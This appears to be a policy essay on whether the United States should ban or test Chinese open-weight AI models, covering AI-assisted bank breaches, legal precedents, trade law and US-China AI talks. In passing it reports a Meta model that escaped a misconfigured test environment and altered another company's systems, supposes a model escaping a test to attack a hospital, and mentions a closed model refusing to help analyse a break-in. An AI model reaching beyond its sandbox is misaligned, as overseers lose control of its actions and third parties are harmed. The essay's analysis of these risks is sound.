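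CrowdStrike had moderate confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money, but the attacker's identity and the full extent of the breaches remained unconfirmed, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). The main server was in Hong Kong. CrowdStrike thought the attacker probably used DeepSeek's model through an API reseller, according to a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026).

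An American ban on DeepSeek's models would probably not have prevented the breaches, which the House Homeland Security Committee called "an early warning" in its November report on Chinese models. The server and the victims were outside the United States, and the attacker probably was too. The ban would have mattered only if the reseller relied on American servers, and none of the published findings suggest that it did. The attacker could also have switched to GLM-5.3, and a ban on both Chinese models would still have left Grok available.

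American companies had some control over other parts of the operation. Anthropic and xAI could close accounts linked to the attacks. ARTEX was on GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, so the U.S. government could have ordered its removal. After the breaches became public, the developer stopped releasing public versions and the GitHub page disappeared, but anyone who had already downloaded the program could keep it.

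The case is good evidence that a U.S. ban would do little to stop attackers abroad. It is weaker evidence that the same is true of less skilled American attackers, who may depend more on websites and payment services that the government can regulate. It also does not show that the attacker needed an open-weight model, since people can buy access to closed models from resellers in much the same way.

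### Earlier attempts to suppress files

American authorities and companies have tried several times to suppress files that people could copy freely. In 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Lech Johansen, helped publish DeCSS, a short program that decrypted DVDs. Film studios sued Eric Corley, whose magazine *2600* had posted the program online, and in 2000 a federal judge ordered him to remove it and to stop deliberately linking to other copies. Opponents responded by printing the code on T-shirts and turning it into a poem, and DeCSS and its successors remained easy to find.

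The same copyright law was more effective against commercial use. In 2004 a court barred 321 Studios, an American company, from selling its popular DVD-copying software, and the company closed that year. Americans could still download free programs to copy DVDs, but established companies could not safely sell such software. A ban on a model would probably have a similar result.

The government had even less success with designs for 3D-printed guns. In May 2013, Defense Distributed posted files for the Liberator, a mostly plastic pistol. Within days the State Department told it to take them down, citing export rules for weapons. People had already downloaded the files more than 100,000 times, and copies soon appeared on file-sharing sites. After years of lawsuits, responsibility for most of these files passed to the Commerce Department, which requires a licence to post them online if they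 are ready for a printer to use. Commerce usually exempts published software, but it made an explicit exception for these files. It could try something similar for American model weights, but that could only stop releases that had not yet happened.

Tornado Cash was a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that mixed people's cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. The U.S. Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022, alleging that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder billions of dollars. GitHub removed the source code and suspended some developers' accounts. The next month, Treasury clarified that Americans could lawfully view, copy and discuss the code, and GitHub restored it. Use of Tornado Cash fell sharply but never stopped, because nobody could switch off the programs.

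In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning Tornado Cash. The sanctions law covers foreign property, and the court held that unchangeable programs nobody controls are not property. Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. K3 looks more like property than Tornado Cash did, because Moonshot keeps licensing rights over it.

Large models should be somewhat easier to suppress than these files were. DeCSS was short enough to print on a T-shirt and ran on a home computer, whereas K3 fills most of a large drive and needs data-centre hardware. Few volunteers would pay to distribute a file that size to thousands of strangers. But file-sharing networks can spread that cost by having each downloader pass pieces of the file to others, and the smaller derivatives don't have this problem.

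### Whether the First Amendment would allow a ban

American courts have treated computer code as speech under the First Amendment in at least some circumstances. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), export rules barred a graduate student from posting an encryption program online without a licence. Two of three appeals judges sided with him, reasoning that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other. They held that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, a rule that requires official permission before someone can speak. The full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion. The government then loosened its rules, so the case never produced a binding precedent.

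Supporters of open-weight models can use the same reasoning, but the comparison is imperfect. The judges in *Bernstein* stressed that people can read source code, and they did not decide whether the same protection applied to code that only machines can read. Nobody can read 2.8 trillion weights as an explanation of anything. But researchers study weights to learn how models work, and a developer might argue that choosing how a model answers questions is a form of expression.

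Corley's appeal gives the government a better argument. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the court accepted that computer code can be speech but upheld the order against him because the law targeted what DeCSS did when run, regardless of any ideas the code conveyed. The court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a restriction to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and not to burden substantially more speech than necessary.

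The government would have a good chance of passing that test if it banned a model because it could break into computer networks, but a much worse chance if it banned one for repeating the Chinese Communist Party's views. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that target opinions, and few such laws survive. Congress should therefore not make political bias a criterion in any test that decides whether a model may be published.

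In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed without deciding that the law against TikTok raised a First Amendment issue, applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law unanimously. The justices relied on the government's interest in stopping China from collecting data about 170 million American users. They gave considerable weight to the government's judgement about national security, but emphasised that their ruling was narrow. A company that runs K3 on its own servers does not have to send Moonshot any data, so the government would need to justify a ban by citing a different danger, such as cyberattacks.

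Moonshot probably has no First Amendment rights over what it publishes in Beijing, but American hosts and users do have rights. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad.

The government would also have to explain what a ban could accomplish once copies were widely available. Two courts answered this question differently for DeCSS. The judge in Corley's case rejected the argument that an order would be futile, partly because accepting it would reward people for spreading forbidden material quickly. But in 2004 a California appeals court refused to uphold an order against another man who had posted the program. That lawsuit relied on trade-secret law, and the court found that DeCSS had spread so widely it was probably no longer a secret.

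A ban on commercial hosting would be easier to defend in court than one on possessing weights or publishing research about them. MacCarthy's rule is more vulnerable to legal challenge where it requires American developers to get approval before publishing weights, because that resembles the licensing scheme in *Bernstein*. Congress could reduce this risk by setting clear technical standards and short deadlines, and by letting developers appeal quickly to a court.

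### What a ban would cost, and the alternatives

A ban could deprive defenders of useful tools. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the July break-in after a closed American model refused. A ban with a capability limit near Mythos Preview's level would have allowed GLM-5.2 but not GLM-5.3, which is better at finding flaws and so would also be more useful to defenders. Congress could exempt vetted security teams, but a small company in the middle of an attack might not have time to apply.

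A ban would also raise costs for businesses that chose Chinese models because they are cheap. The 179 companies behind the industry letter stressed that these models were "already available worldwide", according to Just Security. Like Peng, they were concerned that American companies would lose access to models their foreign competitors could still use. MacCarthy agrees that banning open-weight models as a class would be a terrible idea. But he says the wider industry campaign, led by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, went too far by helping to get these models exempted from the government's safety review.

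Anthropic did not sign the letter. MacCarthy criticises the company's call for measures against Chinese distillation as an indirect way to eliminate its main open-source competitors. Distillation is also a poor guide to danger, because a powerful model could be developed without it and a harmless one could owe most of its ability to it. The government would have trouble proving that a model was distilled. AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubts officials' allegation that Fable 5 contributed to K3, because the two releases were probably too close together.

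The two House committees that investigated Chinese models made 12 recommendations in November. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists several, none of which is a general ban:

- **An AI bill of materials.** This is a list of the AI models and other components in a product. It would help a company find a model that turned out to be dangerous.
- **A provenance standard.** Companies would have a common way to record where a model came from, including any model its maker had built on.
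- **Limits on sensitive uses.** Chinese models would be off limits in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.
- **Systematic testing.** The government would evaluate Chinese models regularly instead of choosing a few.
- **An American open-weight initiative.** Companies would get a domestic alternative to cheap Chinese models.

These measures would cost much less than a ban and protect the places where a failure could do the most damage. They would also prepare the government to enforce a ban later. But criminals will not comply with a requirement to list components. The limits on sensitive uses would apply only to Chinese models, so they would not cover an equally dangerous model from another country.

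The proposed American alternative could reduce resistance to a ban. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley that companies and utilities will ignore security to get a lower initial cost. If he is right, many will resist a ban for as long as the Chinese model is the cheapest good option. A competitive American model could give them a legal substitute, much as convenient streaming services helped reduce film and music piracy. But it would not reduce the world's supply of dangerous models, and an American open-weight model with strong hacking skills would add to that supply.

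### What is already law

The federal government has so far restricted its own use of Chinese models but not private use. The Department of Homeland Security has ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026). The order is dated July 24, but the government did not publish it in the Federal Register until October 20. It exempts national security systems and lets agencies request exceptions.

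The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". A broad reading could include a customer-service tool built on a derivative of a DeepSeek model, even if the tool's maker never dealt with DeepSeek. To apply the order to such a tool, an agency would have to find out what model it was built on.

The department used a 2018 law on federal supply chain security that also affects contractors. *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*, the law firm PilieroMazza's guide to an earlier order against the Swiss cybersecurity company Acronis, explains that contractors may not supply a prohibited product or use it in federal contract work, though they can still use it in unrelated business. They must also keep checking a government website for new orders.

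Texas, New York and Virginia restricted DeepSeek on government devices or networks in early 2025, and legislators in Georgia and Kansas proposed similar bans that would also cover other Chinese models, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025).

Congress has considered going further. Representative John Moolenaar's No Adversarial AI Act would keep models from any foreign adversary off federal systems, but it had not passed as of the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). Another bill, which advanced in September, would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

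The DeepSeek order does not stop private businesses or individuals from using the company's models, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). It names only one developer and does not depend on any safety test. The order does not cover GLM-5.3, despite that model's hacking ability, because Zhipu made it.

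## Whether the rule would bring other countries to cooperate

An American ban on GLM-5.3 would leave the model legal in most of the world, including places where an attacker could rent servers to run it. MacCarthy says the remedy is international cooperation, above all with China. He notes that American and Chinese police already work together against child abuse networks and online scam centres, and he thinks joint work on AI could last if the common interest is "clear, narrow, and technical".

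Cooperation could mean at least four things here, and an American testing rule would encourage some of them much more than others.

| Kind of cooperation | Example from another field | What it would do about a model that failed U.S. tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Compliance:** a foreign company follows U.S. rules in order to sell to Americans | Chinese drug factories admit FDA inspectors | The company stops selling the model in the United States and may carry on elsewhere |
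| **Adoption:** another state writes a similar rule | Britain barred new Huawei 5G equipment in 2020, after the United States had restricted the company | The other state may refuse the model too, if its tests and limits are similar |
| **Recognition:** states accept each other's test results | The United States and the EU rely on each other's inspections of drug factories | Other states learn of the failure, but each still decides what to do |
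| **Joint restriction:** states agree to keep the same product out of circulation | China put all fentanyl-type drugs under control in 2019, as Washington had asked | Official sources close in every state that takes part |

Companies often comply with foreign rules without their own governments passing similar laws or agreeing to cooperate. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, but Congress has not passed an equivalent law, and the United States has no agreement with the EU to withdraw a model that either side considers dangerous. Moonshot could likewise submit a model to CAISI, pass its tests, and collect hosting fees from American cloud firms without any change in Chinese law.

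A product that one country refuses can also stay in use elsewhere. The United States stopped authorising new Huawei telecoms equipment in 2022, but phone companies in much of Asia and Africa kept buying it. If Kimi K3.1 Pro failed CAISI's testing, a company in Malaysia could still download the weights from a Chinese repository and sell access to customers across the region. The company would break no American law as long as it avoided American customers and suppliers.

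Joint restriction is the hardest kind of cooperation to get, but it is the only kind that could prevent copies of an open-weight model from existing, and it could do so only if the states acted before the model's release.

### What Washington would have to offer

MacCarthy argues that the United States would have more leverage in talks with China if every model, open or closed, had to meet American safety requirements to enter the market. He writes that exempting open-weight models from the government's review "gives away an incentive" for China to cooperate. Chinese developers of open-weight models can already reach American users without any test, so Beijing has no need to negotiate about how testing should work. His rule would give Beijing a reason to care who ran the tests, what they covered and who saw the results.

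The size of this incentive depends on how much Chinese companies earn from Americans, which for most open-weight developers is still fairly little. It is also hard to use the rule as leverage and keep it neutral. If any model that passes can be sold, Moonshot gets access by passing and Beijing doesn't have to concede anything. If Washington withholds access from a model that has passed until Beijing agrees to something else, the rule is no longer a safety test. The United States could avoid this problem by bargaining over the testing arrangements instead. For example, it could offer to accept some Chinese test results or to keep a developer's records away from the agencies that enforce export controls.

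Officials might also let a dangerous model through in exchange for something unrelated. In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms manufacturer that had violated sanctions and then broken the settlement over them. ZTE soon halted its main operations. President Trump announced in May that he was working with Xi Jinping, China's president, to get the company back into business, and Commerce lifted the ban in July after ZTE agreed to pay a $1 billion fine. Beijing could reasonably expect to negotiate over a failed safety test too.

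### Retaliation and the charge of protectionism

China could not retaliate very effectively by banning American models, because OpenAI and Anthropic already do not offer theirs in mainland China. But it could restrict exports. In October 2025 it announced broad export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment. Within weeks the two governments agreed to a truce: China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. A testing rule that shut out several leading Chinese models might provoke a similar response, and Washington would then have to decide whether to keep the rule despite the retaliation.

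Beijing would be more likely to retaliate if it saw the tests as protectionism, and even a carefully written rule could look that way. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, while the strongest American models are closed. If testers count safeguards that a developer runs on its own servers, a closed American model could pass even if it were better at hacking than a Chinese open-weight model that failed. Testers would have a sound reason to treat the two differently, because people who download weights can leave the safeguards out. But the rule would still take access mainly from Chinese companies and shift customers mainly to American ones.

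American officials have made the safety explanation harder to believe. In September, President Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Lim and Wen, *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*, 2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that U.S. labs had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

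An exemption for only American open-weight models would do the most damage to cooperation. Accounts differ on whether the government's unpublished framework exempts all open-weight models or only American ones, and MacCarthy gives an example of how arbitrary either exemption could be. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because an outside testing firm had misconfigured the environment, and the model altered another company's systems. In August, Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version. MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting that version from the same testing merely because Meta intends to give it away. If Washington exempted it but tested Kimi K3, Chinese officials could easily rebut any claim that the rule was neutral.

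Other countries would pay attention to this argument because China is offering them an alternative. In July, Xi launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai and promised to provide AI as an "international public good". Asia Times (2026) reported that China also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, at the conference. According to Lim and Wen, many analysts see WAICO as a rival to Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on chips, AI and critical minerals. Chinese state media describe American technology controls as an attempt to build an "AI Iron Curtain".

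Adopting an American-style rule would hurt a country whose companies rely on free Chinese models. Its government might adopt one anyway if it feared cyberattacks enough, but it would find it easier to delay if the rule looked like trade policy.

### What trade law would ask of the tests

The United States and China both belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose agreements limit how a member can treat foreign products and services. Whether a model counts as a good or a service under these agreements is unsettled. Access through an API looks like a service and a hard drive full of weights is a good, but a free download fits neither category neatly. The main questions would be similar however a model is classified.

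One consideration is whether the rule treats foreign models as well as comparable American ones. In 2009 Congress banned flavoured cigarettes to discourage young people from smoking, but left out menthol. Indonesia, which supplied most of the clove cigarettes sold in the United States, complained to the WTO. In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that reducing youth smoking was a legitimate aim, but ruled against the United States because most menthol cigarettes were American and they appealed to young people for much the same reason. A testing rule that exempted only American open-weight models would have the same flaw. A distinction between open and closed models would be easier to defend, provided an equally capable American open-weight model would also fail the test.

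For goods, a technical rule must also restrict trade no more than its purpose requires, and should use relevant international standards where they are suitable. Members must accept other countries' test results if they are satisfied that the foreign procedures give equivalent assurance. No agreed international standard yet sets a limit on a model's hacking ability, so CAISI would have considerable freedom to set its own limits, but it would be wise to publish its criteria and explain each limit.

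The United States could defend the rule under the WTO's national security exception. It says each country judges for itself when the exception applies, but WTO panels rejected that view in 2022, in disputes over American steel and aluminium tariffs. The rulings had little practical effect. The United States has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear appeals since 2019, so a government that loses before a panel can appeal and leave the case unresolved indefinitely. Trade law would therefore probably not stop the rule, though a clear violation would give China a respectable justification for retaliating.

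### Testing bodies that already work together

Governments have cooperated on testing without any market-access rule. The American and British institutes agreed in April 2024 to work together, and later that year jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In July 2026 the two institutes, CAISI and UK AISI, extended their joint testing to a Chinese model, Kimi K3, and published shared findings on its hacking ability. The assessment did not commit either government to any action, and neither removed K3 from its market.

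A wider group began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members compare methods and do not approve or refuse models.

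The network's first joint exercise tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and showed that small differences in how institutes set up a test could change the results. A second, published in June 2025, tested models from Mistral and Google in ten languages, including Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The institutes could download the weights of all these models, which made it simple for several countries to test the same models. A third exercise, the following month, covered AI agents, including their handling of sensitive information and their ability to carry out cyberattacks.

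China was not a founding member of the network and did not take part in these exercises. In 2025 a group of Chinese institutions set up the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the foreign institutes, which could exchange testing methods with it. The network grew out of a series of AI safety summits and its members' wish to share scarce expertise, and access to the American market had little to do with its creation. Most of its members are American allies. The network is therefore good evidence that friendly governments can agree on how to test, but much weaker evidence that a market rule would bring in China.

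### The U.S.-China talks

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They held no more until after President Trump and Xi discussed AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that officials planned to discuss the risks of frontier models before Xi's visit to Washington. MacCarthy hoped the United States would use these talks to invite China to help design a testing agency.

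Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed trade and AI in New York on September 20. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to meet again but gave no further details, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). The Chinese commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The talks also covered tariff cuts and an extension of the trade truce.

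Trump and Xi announced at the end of Xi's visit that their countries would hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, still called it artificial intelligence in *Urgent* (2026).

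In November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing methods could be an early step towards each country recognising the other's tests. But the article also noted that Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

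The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Udinmwen reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how that would work. The next round of the AI dialogue was also due in November, but neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's reported remarks mentioned a separate session.

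None of these agreements requires a developer to submit a model, or either government to restrict one. They could still be useful. If a Chinese model escaped from a test and attacked an American hospital, a working channel between the two governments might help Beijing find the developer quickly and persuade Washington that the attack was an accident.

The talks can be read as evidence for or against MacCarthy's bargaining argument. China agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel while American policy exempted China's open-weight models from review, so a market-access rule was not necessary to get those agreements. But China gave up very little, as MacCarthy would predict if Washington had given away its leverage. The shared fear of an accident seems enough to explain an incident channel but might not persuade either country to hold back a valuable model.

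Running the talks through trade officials gives AI a regular place on the agenda, but it also makes it easier for a dispute over tariffs or chips to interrupt work on safety. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, written around the May summit, the trade teams had a relatively stable channel because they met often, and the AI dialogue was likely to lean towards trade-related issues such as export controls. In the same week as the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad.

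Narrow, technical cooperation has broken down this way before. In August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China suspended its work with the United States on illegal drugs, cross-border crime and the return of illegal immigrants, even though the two countries had a common interest in all three. Work on drugs did not properly resume until after Xi met President Biden in November 2023. The police cooperation that MacCarthy cites as a model for AI hasn't always survived other disagreements, though he may be right that AI cooperation can.

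### How the distillation dispute affects trust

On September 8, less than two weeks before the New York talks, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling U.S. models on an industrial scale. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026) lists DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba among them. Moonshot had already denied distilling K3 from other companies' models.

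The two governments disagree about who did the distillation and whether it is wrong. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation in July talks as a standard technique. Developers routinely use it on their own models, and no law forbids it as such, although OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit customers from using their models' outputs to build competitors. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was one of several reasons.

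The accusations give Chinese companies more reason to keep their training records from American inspectors. American companies have a similar fear about Chinese testers, because a thorough evaluation resembles distillation in that the tester gives the model many difficult tasks and keeps the answers. In the joint assessment of K3, UK AISI and CAISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each of ten attempts at a simulated network attack. If a Chinese state laboratory ran the same test on an American model with its safeguards off, it would have detailed records of how the model attacks a network, which would be excellent training data.

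Testers could reduce this risk by working on the developer's own machines and taking away only the scores, or a third country could run the tests. Neither would reassure a Chinese company worried about what its training records might prove.

### Recognising each other's tests

Under mutual recognition, testers in China and the United States would examine their own country's models, and each government would accept the other's results. Chinese engineers would show their training records only to Chinese officials, which avoids most of the objections to foreign inspection. Each government would still decide which results were good enough for its own market.

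CAISI would have to trust a laboratory answerable to the Chinese government, and even close partners take a long time to build that kind of trust. The United States and the EU agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections of drug factories, but the FDA did not begin to rely on European inspections until 2017. It assessed each member state's inspectors separately and finished those assessments in July 2019. The agreement covers only inspections, so a company still needs separate approval to sell a new drug in each market.

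Chinese test results are easier to verify for open-weight AI models than for drugs, because CAISI can repeat the tests on its own computers. A few checks on each release would show fairly quickly whether the Chinese laboratory was reporting honestly. CAISI could not check a closed model as easily, or verify what a Chinese report said about training data.

An agreement to recognise tests would not affect weights that people had already downloaded. If a Chinese laboratory found a serious problem with a released model and reported it promptly, American companies could stop using the model sooner. A report made before release could give both governments grounds to act, but the agreement would not require them to.

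### A neutral international agency

MacCarthy would ultimately prefer a neutral agency that applies the same standards to American and Chinese models. In his Just Security article, he acknowledges that China's safety work lags behind America's, but says Chinese officials, academics and companies increasingly focus on the same dangers as their American counterparts.

The agency would need access to unreleased models to be of much use, and the countries with the most advanced models have the most to hide. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, has the same problem. Countries without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must put all their nuclear material under its safeguards, but the United States and China, as recognised nuclear powers, choose which civilian sites to make available. They would probably want similar privileges over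 AI. The June executive order set up a classified process to measure models' hacking abilities, and it is hard to imagine the NSA sharing the details with an agency that employed Chinese staff.

Even a well-run agency could not decide by measurement alone how much hacking ability is too much. MacCarthy wants governments to defer to the agency, which would mean letting it make that judgement for them. An agency that only published measurements would be easier to set up, and each country could set its own limit. China might also prefer expanding WAICO, which it helped create and which is based in Shanghai, to joining a new body designed in Washington.

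The agency could not recall public weights. If the United States and China both ordered repositories to remove a model that had failed the agency's test, the two orders would close more sources than an American order alone, but private copies and repositories in third countries would remain.

Acting before a model's release would depend mostly on the Chinese government, because only it can legally compel Zhipu to keep the weights on the company's own servers. China's proposed export rules would give the government a convenient way to do this. The October draft would grant open-source releases automatic licences, but the government could instead make the most capable models wait 30 days for test results from its own laboratory or an international one. It would presumably ask the United States to hold back American open-weight models on the same terms, which the US government could not promise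 while its own testing remained voluntary.
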